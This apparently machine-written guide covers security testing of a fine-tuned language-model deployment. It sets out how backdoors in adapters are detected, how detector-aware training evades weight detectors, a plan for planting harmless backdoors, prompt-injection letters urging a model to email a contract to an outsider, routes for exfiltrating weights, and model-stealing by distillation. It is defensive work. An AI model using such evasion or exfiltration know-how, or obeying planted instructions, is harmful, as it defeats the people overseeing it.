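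This approach needs many labelled examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. It also cites work in which adapter detection fell from 1.00 (perfect) on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 is chance. The example company's model is ten times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model.

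Khilar's own method is designed to recover part of the trigger from the weights. It subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares these scores with those from several clean fine-tunes, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

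Khilar then attacked the method. In one attack, the training process kept the backdoor out of the early layers and filled them with unrelated changes. The method recovered none of 16 triggers, although this attack also destroyed the backdoor in four of the models. In another, the training process penalised the pattern that the detector looks for. The detector failed on both backdoors at every penalty strength, while the backdoors still worked every time. An attacker who knows how a detector works may therefore be able to evade it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar's experiments used full fine-tuning on models of about 360 million parameters, so they don't show how the method would perform on the example company's adapters.

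Khilar reviews proofs that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of network so that no efficient inspection of the weights will find it. The proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they are more relevant to a base model from an untrusted source than to an adapter the company trained on a customer's records.

Other detectors examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple classifier that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024. It separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. The classifier needed no examples of the trigger, but it works only when somebody enters it, so it is better suited to monitoring a live service than to approving an adapter before release.

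Activations have been less useful for finding a trigger in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour, so trying to repair a model by switching off such a feature may leave the backdoor working.

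### Planting a harmless backdoor

Published detection rates come from other models, triggers and reviewers. The company can measure its own rate by planting known backdoors and checking how many its process finds:

1. One person, the planter, prepares 20 poisoned datasets and 20 clean ones from invented records, and keeps a sealed list of which is which.
2. The planter submits them through the normal upload route of an isolated training system.
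3. The company trains an adapter on each dataset with its usual settings.
4. The planter privately confirms that each backdoor works.
5. The reviewers apply their normal checks in the normal time, without knowing how many datasets are poisoned.

The triggers should vary, with examples such as a fixed phrase, a city, a language or a formal style. The harmless behaviour could be a recognisable sentence, a switch from English to French, or a call to a test tool that only writes to a log. The planter should also vary the number of poisoned records, for example 25, 50 and 100. A dataset that doesn't produce a working backdoor can still test the data review, but it shouldn't count as a miss for the model checks.

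If the reviewers find 14 of the 20, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. Even finding all ten in a trial of ten shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 74%. The report should also give the number of false alarms among the clean datasets and state which check found each backdoor. If the data review finds nearly all of the backdoors and the model tests find none, the company would have little protection against a base model or downloaded adapter that was already poisoned.

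Forty training runs on a 70-billion-parameter model may be expensive. The company can practise on a smaller model, but it needs at least some runs at full size because detection can get much worse as models grow.

In a second round, the planter should know exactly which checks the reviewers use and try to avoid them. The planter could spread poisoned records across many accounts, choose a trigger that depends on context, or train an adapter to evade a weight detector. The company should report this round separately, since averaging it with the first would hide how the process performs against an attacker who has studied it. Afterwards, the team deletes the planted adapters and checks that none has reached the production registry.

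## How do you test who can reach, use or copy the model?

An adapter that passes the poisoning tests still holds what one customer's records taught it, so the company has to control who can use or copy it. It can lose a model in three ways:

| Loss | Likely attacker | Main controls | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | Someone with a stolen key, or a way around the gateway | Authentication and permissions | Send requests that the sender has no right to make |
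| Theft of the weights | An intruder on a server, or an employee | Few copies, few readers, outbound limits | Try to send out a harmless file |
| Imitation | A customer, or someone posing as one | Monitoring and limits on use | Collect answers on a large scale, as an imitator would |

These controls can't replace one another, because someone who steals the adapter file no longer needs a key, and someone with a valid key can imitate the model without access to the file.

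### How many models are open to strangers

In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, or internet addresses where AI software accepts requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a login before the server returns anything, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). The other 98% were not necessarily open to strangers, because a service can also check for a key later, when a request reaches the model.

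Other scans covered different sets of servers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded every public server running Ollama over 293 days. Intruder, a security company, searched public certificate records for servers with names such as "ai" or "llm". *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), from the security company Wiz, tested public LiteLLM gateways.

| Scan | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mysterium VPN | AI endpoints with an HTTP authentication gate | 2% of 36,769 |
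| SentinelLABS | All Ollama servers seen over 293 days | 175,108, of which 36% appeared only once |
| Intruder | Ollama servers without authentication | 1,652 of more than 5,200 |
| Shriki | LiteLLM gateways that accepted the default master key or needed no login | 9.6% of 3,074 |

The total of 175,108 open Ollama servers is much higher than the number open at any one time. About 23,000 stayed reachable and produced most of the activity.

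Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that Ollama's developers repeatedly declined to add a login and advised users to put a separate proxy in front of the server. Anyone who changes the setting without adding a proxy lets outsiders use the model without logging in.

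The example company can't tell from these rates whether it has an open endpoint. Its testers should scan all its addresses from outside, including those of test servers and engineers' machines, and compare the results with the inventory.

### Testing every way in

A gateway may check keys correctly at its main address but not at others. In LiteLLM, the address for MCP tools had its own login check. If a token failed that check, the gateway let the request through anyway, because the token might belong to an outside service such as GitHub. Shriki found that any token would therefore open a session with access to the tools the gateway offered to every user. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-59822, but attackers have already used it.

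Testers therefore send the same set of requests to every address the gateway offers:

| Request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Customer A's key, for A's adapter | An answer |
| No key, an expired key or a random string | Refusal |
| A's key, for customer B's adapter | Refusal |
| A's key, for the list of available models | Only the models A may use |
| A's key, for B's usage records or an administrative setting | Refusal |
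| A key that the company has just revoked | Refusal within the agreed time |
| A valid key, sent straight to the inference engine | No connection |

They should also check the engine's log after each refusal, to confirm that the engine did no work.

Missing authentication settings need a separate test. In older versions of LiteLLM, every user had administrator rights if nobody had configured authentication. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) reports a flaw in another gateway that attackers could exploit when management authentication was off. Testers can check that a copy of the company's gateway refuses to start when the key setting is blank. They should also try any default passwords in the product's documentation.

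### Leaked keys and open relays

If a customer's web page or phone app calls the gateway directly, it has to contain a key, and anyone who has the page or app can extract that key. AppSec Labs searches client code, mobile packages, configuration addresses and server replies for such keys. The usual remedy is to keep the key on the customer's own server, which forwards the requests.

That server can then become an open relay, which forwards any prompt to any model. Testers log in as an ordinary user and ask for an unrelated task, another adapter and a longer answer than the app normally allows. A chat feature will always let some unrelated prompts through, so the test focuses on whether the server chooses the model and settings itself. The server should also record which user sent each request. Otherwise, the company could trace misuse to a customer but not to a person.

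Some gateways can also relay requests to other machines. LiteLLM lets an administrator forward requests to any address without checking it, and Shriki used this to obtain cloud credentials. LiteLLM's maintainers do not consider this a vulnerability, so it has no CVE number and no fix. Testers can test this forwarding with the internal recorder they used for image addresses.

Keys also leak through logs, tickets and outside services. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and fake credentials. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, dropped three providers and stopped listing 125 endpoints as eligible for its zero-data-retention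 option (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026).

The example company can use the same method on itself. It creates several gateway keys with no permissions and leaves one in a log, one in a ticket and one on an engineer's laptop. The testers then use one key from outside and time how long the alarm takes. Any later use of another key suggests a leak from the place where that key was left.

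### An attack on a LiteLLM gateway

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three attacks that Microsoft investigated. One targeted a LiteLLM gateway through its network interface and was separate from the March compromise of the LiteLLM package.

Microsoft considers it highly likely that the attacker exploited a flaw in the exposed gateway, and points to two that work together. One let a logged-in user run commands through an address for testing MCP tools, and the other could weaken the login check protecting that address.

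The attacker's program first read the gateway's environment variables, which are settings a running program holds in memory. It searched them for model-provider keys, the master key, passwords and the database address, and sent what it found to an outside server. It had three ways to send the data, in case one failed.

The attacker then installed a disguised cryptocurrency miner and removed competing miners. The attacker also used the stolen database address to copy the tables that held the model settings and the keys the gateway had issued to its users, and sent the data out in small pieces. To keep access, the attacker added an SSH login key to a service account and gave the malicious programs names resembling ordinary Linux services.

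This was one gateway, so we can't tell from it how common such attacks are. But Wiz's decoy servers also recorded credential theft and cryptomining on LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Testers can repeat the main steps harmlessly on a copy of the gateway that holds only fake keys. They run a program under the gateway's account and try to:

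- read the environment variables;
- copy the table of customers' keys;
- add a login key to the account;
- contact an outside machine they own.

Each attempt should fail or raise an alert. Microsoft recommends moving provider keys out of environment variables into a managed secret store, limiting what the gateway can read in its database, and giving each team its own key with a spending limit. A secret store helps less once an attacker controls the gateway, because the attacker can request keys just as the gateway does. The test should therefore request a key from the store as the gateway would, and check that the store logs the request.

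The company should also rehearse the recovery. In another of the three attacks, the attacker altered the document-search system RAGFlow to send out each new provider key as somebody entered it. A company that replaced its keys before removing the altered program would have given the attacker the new keys.

### Every copy and every reader

To test for weight theft, testers first trace where the weights are. A finished adapter in the example deployment may exist in:

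- the training job's output folder;
- the registry;
- backups of either;
- the inference server's disk;
- the server's main memory and GPU memory;
- crash reports, which may contain a copy of memory;
- engineers' laptops.

OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends keeping model parameters in separate areas that only people who work with them can access, with encryption and logging. Encryption protects the weights if a disk or backup is stolen, but does little against an intruder on the running server, because the engine needs the decrypted weights there.

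The registry's permission list includes only some of the people and programs that can read an adapter. Anyone who can restore a backup, copy a server's disk or change permissions can usually get the same file. A company might also overlook a reader such as a tuning job's service identity, which could export stored data in Unit 42's work on Vertex AI.

Testers place a dummy adapter in every location and try to copy it with a test account for each role. The test fails if a role that doesn't need the adapter can read it, or if a successful copy leaves no record. Testers should also report how many people and programs can read each real adapter, because a company can often reduce that number with little effort.

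### How fast a model can leave

An intruder who can read the weights still has to get them out. The time this takes is:

time = file size ÷ transfer rate

Copying the 140-gigabyte model at 10 megabytes a second takes almost four hours. A thief could first convert the weights to four bits each, which cuts the file to 35 gigabytes and the time to about an hour. The smaller copy loses some quality but is still useful, and 72% of the model formats that SentinelLABS saw on public Ollama servers were 4-bit.

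From the example company, a thief would want an adapter, which might take up only 400 megabytes for a model of this size.

| File | Size | At 1 MB/s | At 10 MB/s | At 100 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 140 GB | 39 hours | 3.9 hours | 23 minutes |
| 4-bit copy | 35 GB | 9.7 hours | 58 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Adapter | 400 MB | 7 minutes | 40 seconds | 4 seconds |

The time limit covers both raising the alarm and stopping the transfer. If the alarm goes off after 30 minutes and an engineer takes another 40 to respond, the transfer of the 4-bit copy will already have finished. Copying an adapter takes too little time for anyone to intervene, so the server has to block unapproved connections automatically.

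Testers check the block with a file of random data the size of an adapter. Random data doesn't compress, so the transfer takes as long as the calculation predicts. They try to send the file from the inference server to a machine they own, using each of these routes:

- an ordinary web upload;
- a storage account that belongs to the testers, at the cloud provider the company uses;
- domain-name lookups, which can carry small amounts of data;
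- another internal server that has wider internet access;
- many small pieces sent over several days.

A firewall that permits the cloud provider's address may let through an upload to any account there, including a thief's. Sending a file in small pieces can avoid triggering an alarm that measures only speed. A 35-gigabyte file sent over 30 days averages 13.5 kilobytes a second. The alarm should also track the total sent to each destination.

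Testers judge the result by what arrives at their machine. Their report should give the number of bytes that arrived, the time until an alert and the time until the transfer stopped.

### RAND's security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who wants them. RAND, a US research institute, set out five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024):

| Level | Attacker that the defences should probably stop |
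|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

RAND wrote the levels mainly for developers of the most advanced models. It concluded that protection from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

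For the example company, level 3 is a reasonable goal, because its adapters would interest criminals or a departing employee more than a foreign intelligence service. The levels also help the company interpret test results. If two testers fail to copy an adapter in two weeks, that is some evidence that the company meets level 2, but almost none that it meets level 4, where an attacker might spend months and use unknown flaws. To find out whether an insider could copy an adapter, the company has to give the testers an employee's access.

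### Confidential computing

Confidential computing encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read it. The hardware also signs an attestation of the code inside the protected area. If the company releases adapter keys only to attested servers, as in the firmware tests, confidential computing protects the adapter while the engine uses it.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell hardware with this feature, and several companies already serve models on it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two failures in November, neither of which required breaking the hardware. A server at the provider Phala ran in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and an attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard. At another provider, NEAR AI, the protected code included a version of SGLang with no password on its administrative addresses.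 A separate flaw in NEAR's proxy let an outside request through, and the attacker ran code inside the protected area.

NEAR AI's attestation could be correct and still give no warning, because it identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is safe. A volunteer review had noted the missing password in August. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, from 2025.

The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing under $1,000 can read traffic between a processor and its memory. The researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and showed that an attacker could use the keys to defeat the checks on NVIDIA's protected GPUs. The attack needs physical access, so it matters most to a company that rents machines in somebody else's building.

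Testers can look for the gap that Miller describes, a setting that the machine's operator can change without changing the attestation. On a spare server, they:

1. turn on developer mode;
2. remove an administrative password;
3. point the logs at another machine;
4. start an older version of the engine with a known flaw.

After each change, testers request the adapter's key. If the key server releases it, either the attestation does not cover the change or nobody has configured the server to reject it.

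### What answers reveal about a model

Someone who copies a model by imitation works only from its answers. Those answers can reveal some of the weights if the gateway returns enough detail with each one.

To choose a token, the model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by its final layer of weights, W:

scores = W × h

A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying a vector h by a matrix W, its final layer. If h has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each step produces 100,000 scores, but every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 columns of W. Someone who collects enough of these lists can work out the size of h and recover W, apart from an unknown linear transformation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used this method to extract the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The method needs information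 about token probabilities, so the gateway should block requests to see or adjust them unless a customer needs this. Testers can check by sending both kinds of request.

The rest of the weights are much harder to recover, because many different sets of weights would give the same answers. An imitator usually settles for copying the model's behaviour. In distillation, someone sends many prompts to one model and trains another on the answers. The new model behaves similarly on prompts like those sent, but may differ greatly on other prompts.

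The example company's model is easier to imitate than one that is entirely secret, because an imitator can download the same base model and needs to reproduce only the effect of one adapter. The poisoning study by Bowen and colleagues used 5,000 examples for each fine-tune, which is a rough guide to how many answers an imitator would need. At one request a minute, a single account could collect that many in three and a half days.

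### Large-scale distillation

The developers of the most advanced models face larger campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. Both reports rely on the developers' own records and judgement of who was responsible, and both companies have a commercial interest in the matter.

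Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Many honest users send more than that, so a limit on each account would have missed most of the campaign.

Relay servers make the accounts harder to connect. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 10,000 of these servers and studied 100, most of which carried traffic from China to Western AI services. Some groups of servers were used to get around regional bans, and others appeared to be used for distillation. This evidence can do little more than suggest distillation, because a relay hides who is using it.

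### Simulating a campaign

OWASP recommends monitoring use across accounts and over time. To test whether this works, the testers collect 5,000 answers from a test adapter in three ways, without telling the monitoring staff when:

1. One account sends varied questions as fast as its limit allows.
2. Twenty accounts send 250 questions each over two weeks, from different network addresses.
3. The same twenty accounts mix their questions with ordinary support work.

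The main result is how many answers the testers had collected when somebody first investigated, and how many they had when the gateway cut them off. If they collected all 5,000 before anyone noticed, the monitoring failed, even if a report at the end of the month showed the increase. The testers can also train an adapter on the answers and compare it with the original. If 1,000 answers already give a close copy, an alarm at 3,000 is too late.

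A serious objection to this kind of monitoring is that legitimate heavy use looks much the same as abuse. A customer may summarise 20,000 old complaints in one night, or run the same questions after every update to check its own software. Cimpanu notes that companies also use relay servers for ordinary purposes, such as storing answers to save money.

Suppose one of 200 heavily used accounts is copying the model. An alarm that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts would produce about ten false alarms for each real one. If the gateway blocked every flagged account, most of the blocked customers would be honest.

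Defenders can look for signs of copying other than query volume. Someone copying a model tends to cover many topics evenly, rarely asks follow-up questions and may reuse one template across accounts that share a payment card. A careful copier can avoid some of these signs by mixing in realistic work, but this makes the copying slower and more expensive.

The company has only a few business customers, so when one's use rises, it can also slow the account and ask the customer why, instead of blocking it. A public service with millions of users can't do this so easily. The test should therefore include a real bulk job from a cooperative customer, and count it as a failure if the gateway cuts that customer off.

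The company first has to decide whether it loses anything when a customer imitates its own adapter, because the customer supplied the records and its contract may let it train another model on the answers. The monitoring team needs to know what each contract allows before treating a heavy user as a suspect.

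## Which test checks which control, and when should it run again?

The example company now has too many tests to run after every change. It can track them in one table that links each control to a test, an owner and the changes that make an old result unreliable.

### The control-to-test table

The 16 rows below are a selection. The full table would have a row for every control the company relies on and would name a person where these rows give a job title.

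| Row | Area | Control | Test | Evidence of a pass | Weakness | Owner | Run again after a change of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply chain | The server opens only files with approved hashes | Swap in usable weights with one changed byte | No process opens the file, and an alert arrives | CWE-345 | Registry manager | Model, adapter, engine version |
| 2 | Supply chain | The registry refuses pickle files | Submit a harmless pickle file with a safetensors extension | The registry rejects it | CWE-502 | Registry manager | Registry version |
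| 3 | Supply chain | The build system ignores very new packages | Request a package released that morning | The installation fails | CWE-1357 | Build lead | Build tool |
| 4 | Resources | Each customer has a limit on cache use | One test customer tries to fill the cache while another sends short requests | 99% of the short requests start within the agreed time | CWE-770 | Serving lead | Model, engine version |
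| 5 | Resources | Customers do not share cache entries | Two customers send the same invented text | The server's counter shows no reuse between them | CWE-208 | Serving lead | Engine version, gateway version |
| 6 | Resources | Overlapping requests do not affect each other | Ask questions with known answers alone, then under mixed load | The answers match, apart from near-ties | CWE-362 | Serving lead | Model, engine version |
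| 7 | Plugins | The search service checks the user's permissions | Request customer B's contract with customer A's token | "Not found", and the index releases no text | CWE-639 | Search lead | Search tool, permission |
| 8 | Plugins | The code runner has no internet connection | Run a program that contacts the testers' machine | That machine records no connection | CWE-923 | Code-runner lead | Code runner, network rule |
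| 9 | Plugins | The orchestration loop blocks altered tools | Change one word of a test tool's description | The tool stays blocked until somebody approves it | CWE-345 | Orchestration lead | Any tool, loop version |
| 10 | Plugins | Closing more than 20 tickets needs approval | Try to close 21 | The last one stays open | No close match | Ticketing lead | Ticketing tool, permission |
| 11 | Fine-tuning | An edited training record needs new approval | Edit an approved test record | The training job refuses the dataset | CWE-367 | Training lead | Upload route, permission |
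| 12 | Fine-tuning | The release review catches poisoned adapters | Submit planted and clean datasets without telling reviewers which are which | Detections and false alarms both meet their targets | No close match | Training lead | Model, review method |
| 13 | Fine-tuning | The release process rejects adapters that have become less safe | Compare refusals with those of a clean control adapter | The difference stays within the agreed limit | No close match | Training lead | Model, adapter |
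| 14 | Model access | A key works only for its owner's adapter | Request B's adapter with A's key at every gateway address | Refusal, and the engine does no work | CWE-863 | Gateway lead | Adapter, gateway version, permission |
| 15 | Model access | Administrative addresses on the engine require credentials | Send commands without credentials from every starting point | Refusal, and the settings stay the same | CWE-306 | Serving lead | Engine version, network rule |
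| 16 | Model access | The server cannot send files to unapproved addresses | Send out random data the size of an adapter | No bytes reach the testers' machine | CWE-923 | Network lead | Network rule |

Row 7, for example, covers the earlier test of whether a user at customer A can read customer B's contract. The search lead keeps the log showing that no text left the index. The lead also records the date, the search tool's version and the permission settings, so that anyone can later see which system passed.

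CWE-639 is the general weakness in which a user gets around an access check by changing an identifier, such as a file number. The label helps the search lead find standard advice and spot the same mistake in other tools. Rows 10, 12 and 13 are better left without a label because the catalogue describes flaws in software and hardware, and none is a close match. For example, a customer whose training records made an adapter less safe has not exploited such a flaw.

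### Controls without tests, and tests without controls

If a control has no test, the company is assuming that it works. For example, a spending alarm set up two years ago may send its warnings to an employee who has since left. An auditor who read only the list of controls would still count that alarm.

A test with no control is a less obvious defect. Suppose testers plant 300 letters asking the model to email a contract to an outsider, and the model ignores them all. If no code prevents the ticketing tool from sending the contract, the result depends entirely on the model's behavior, which the next adapter could change. A failed test can also lack a control. If testers show that the weights in GPU memory can change without an alert, but nobody owns a control for this, the same finding will appear in every report.

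The company can find both defects by listing its controls and tests separately and matching them. Any control or test without a match needs an owner and a date. Fuzzing can be matched too, even though testers don't know in advance what they will find, because it checks a property that somebody has to maintain, such as the separation between requests in row 6.

### When a pass expires

A pass applies only to the versions tested, so the company should store each result with the hashes of the model, adapter, engine image and tool definitions, and a copy of the permissions. Before each release, a program compares the stored values with the new ones and marks the affected rows as expired.

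In the table, a new adapter affects rows 1, 13 and 14. A new engine version affects rows 1, 4, 5, 6 and 15, and a changed user permission affects rows 7, 10, 11 and 14. A new tool usually needs new rows as well, because no existing test covers what it can do.

The program itself needs a test. On a copy of the deployment, testers replace one adapter and check that exactly those three rows expire. They then change a permission directly in the ticketing system, outside the normal release process. If no row expires after the second change, the company is tracking only the changes people announce.

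Some results become unreliable even when the company changes nothing, because the operator of a remote tool can replace its code and attackers learn new methods. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating for AI systems, but a company still has to choose how often to repeat each test. Each row should therefore also include a maximum age for the result, perhaps a month for a remote tool and a year for a ticket limit.

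### Appendix E and its CVE numbers

A company building this table could start from Appendix E of the OWASP AI Testing Guide, which lists common components of AI systems and links each to threats, example CVEs and CWEs. A tester can look up a component from the inventory and get a list of things to check.

The CVE numbers are unreliable, however. At least five of them belong to products other than the ones Appendix E names:

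| CVE | Product in Appendix E | Product in the public record | Flaw in the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-48022 | Milvus, a database for document search | Anyscale Ray, which spreads AI work across machines | Outsiders can run code by submitting a job |
| CVE-2023-42793 | Airflow, a job scheduler | JetBrains TeamCity, a build server | Attackers can bypass the login and run code |
| CVE-2023-37925 | n8n, a workflow tool | Zyxel firewalls and wireless access points | A logged-in local user can reach system files |
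| CVE-2023-6836 | MLflow, which tracks models and experiments | Several WSO2 products | A crafted XML file can expose sensitive information |
| CVE-2021-31812 | Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning jobs | Apache PDFBox, a library for reading PDFs | A crafted PDF can cause an endless loop |

The records are *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) and *CVE-2023-37925* from NVD, the US national vulnerability database; *CVE-2023-42793* (2023) and *CVE-2021-31812* from MITRE, which runs the CVE numbering catalogue; and *CVE-2023-6836* (2023) from INCIBE, which republishes the records in Spain.

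A wrong product name can make a company skip a flaw that affects it. Appendix E describes CVE-2021-31812 as a way to run code in Kubeflow, so the example company, which doesn't use Kubeflow, would ignore it. But if its document search reads PDFs with PDFBox 2.0.23 or an earlier 2.0 release, a customer could upload a file that makes the search hang. The TeamCity error could do more harm. A company that built its software with TeamCity and read only Appendix E would have had no reason to check for that flaw, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities 15 days after the record appeared.

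With the opposite mistake, a team that runs Milvus might waste time searching for a fix that does not exist, or record that it has dealt with CVE-2023-48022 and feel safer without reason.

Even after correcting the product name, a company can miss or misread the Ray record. NVD marks the flaw as disputed because Anyscale says nobody should run Ray outside a strictly controlled network, so a company that filters out disputed records would miss it. Ray has offered token authentication since version 2.52.0, but customers have to turn it on, so a recent version number doesn't show that it is in use. The record also lists the weakness as CWE-918, server-side request forgery, but describes an outsider running code through the job interface. A tester who followed the label would check which addresses Ray fetches. A more useful test is to submit a harmless job without credentials and see whether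 it runs, which fits CWE-306, missing authentication.

OWASP still lists the Testing Guide as an incubator project, its early-stage category, but the guide's links between components and threats remain useful for suggesting what to test. Testers should work from their own inventory, open the official record for each CVE, and check the product, affected versions, description and any dispute. A short program can automate the product check by comparing the product name in each record with the name in the company's table.

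### Control catalogues and their force

Customers, auditors and regulators may ask the company to show that it follows a published catalogue. Several catalogues have similar names but very different standing.

NIST's control overlays select and adapt controls from SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, for particular uses of AI. Its Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is organised around the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) lists testable requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. MITRE ATLAS lists attacks.

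| Catalogue | Contents | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays | Controls for five uses of AI | Outline for predictive AI only | Voluntary |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Security outcomes and priorities | Preliminary draft | Voluntary |
| OWASP AISVS | Testable requirements | Version 1.0 published | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| AI Controls Matrix | 243 control objectives in 18 domains, in the July 2025 release | Published | Voluntary, but customers may use it to question suppliers |
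| ETSI EN 304 223 | 13 principles, from design to end of life | Published European standard | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques and case studies | Published, with regular updates | None, because it sets no requirements |

The NIST overlays have official backing but little finished text. NIST planned to issue the first public draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The example company would need the overlays for language models and single agents, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* has neither. NIST also says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. SP 800-53 itself is mandatory for US federal agencies, and may be for companies that run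 systems for them.

The project's new title comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST renamed the overlays on 20 October but left older documents unchanged, so a search for updates needs to include both terms and both abbreviations, COSAiS and COSIS.

The Cyber AI Profile is further along. NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026 and is still reviewing them. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists three working sessions in April and May. The profile covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first corresponds to the table above.

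The AISVS is the easiest to turn into tests. OWASP's *Preface* to the standard requires that people can check each item by testing, inspection or audit, and excludes aspirational advice. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* recommends the standard to heads of security for that reason. The AISVS covers only risks specific to AI, so the company would need another standard for ordinary flaws in its ticketing system. OWASP's *AI Security Verification Standard* keeps version 1.0 in a locked folder while work continues on 1.01, so a company can cite version 1.0 in a contract without worrying that the text will change.

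ATLAS instead helps testers decide what to imitate. NIST also has an attack list, and on 9 November NIST (2026) released a new draft that focuses on AI agents, which is open for comment until 18 December.

For the test in row 15, the closest control in SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the NIST overlays, is AC-3 (Access Enforcement), which requires a system to enforce the permissions its owner has approved. The closest technique in ATLAS is AML.T0049 (Exploit Public-Facing Application). ATLAS also has a relevant case study, AML.CS0023, which GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists among its references for the Ray flaw.

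| | Entry for row 15 | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | AC-3, Access Enforcement | The engine's administrative addresses enforce permissions |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0049, Exploit Public-Facing Application | One route for this attack is closed |

Passing one test does not fully cover either entry. AC-3 applies to every system that makes access decisions, including document search and the registry, and an attacker could exploit a public-facing program in many ways besides the one tested. A company that reports "AC-3: passed" because of row 15 is claiming much more than it tested.

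The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 2026) can save some of this work by linking 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and ATLAS. Given the errors in Appendix E, testers should read the entry each link points to before relying on the link.

### What to test first

The company can rank tests by how much expected loss each could prevent per day of work:

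value per day = b × a × h ÷ c

Here b is the chance that the control is broken without anyone knowing, a is the chance that somebody attacks it within a year if it is broken, h is the loss from an attack, and c is the number of working days the test takes. The formula assumes that the company fixes what the test finds. The figures below are invented.

| Row | b | a | h | c | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
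| 15: Administrative addresses | 10% | 50% | $1 million | 1 | $50,000 |
| 7: Another customer's contract | 10% | 20% | $2 million | 2 | $20,000 |
| 4: Filling the cache | 50% | 20% | $50,000 | 5 | $1,000 |
| 12: Planted backdoors | 50% | 1% | $2 million | 40 | $250 |

The inputs are guesses, so the company should check how much the order depends on them. If backdoor attacks were ten times as likely, row 12 would rise to $2,500 a day and overtake row 4 but stay far below row 7. The order of rows 15 and 7 is less certain, because a modest change in either estimate would reverse it. The company can run both tests in the same week.

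The formula also shows why a change should trigger a test. If the search lead tested row 7 yesterday and nothing has changed since, b is close to zero and another test is worth little. A new version of the search tool raises b, which makes another test more valuable.

Under a strict ranking, laborious tests for rare attacks would always come after easier ones, and the company might never learn whether its reviewers can spot a poisoned adapter. It could reserve about a fifth of its testing time for these tests. It should also run row 1 early, whatever its score, because every other result depends on knowing which files the server is running.

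### Checks on every change and periodic campaigns

Tests that finish within minutes and give a clear yes-or-no result can run automatically before each release. Most tests in the table are of this kind, including the forged search request, the renamed pickle file and the code runner's attempt to reach the internet. A failure should block the release. If someone overrides the block, the table should record who did so and when the exception ends.

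Other tests need many trials, a large share of the GPUs, or people who haven't been told about the test in advance. The company can run these as campaigns, perhaps every three months for cache saturation and planted text, and once a year for planted backdoors and a simulated attempt to copy an adapter. Red teaming also belongs among these campaigns because its value comes from people pursuing a goal across several rows.

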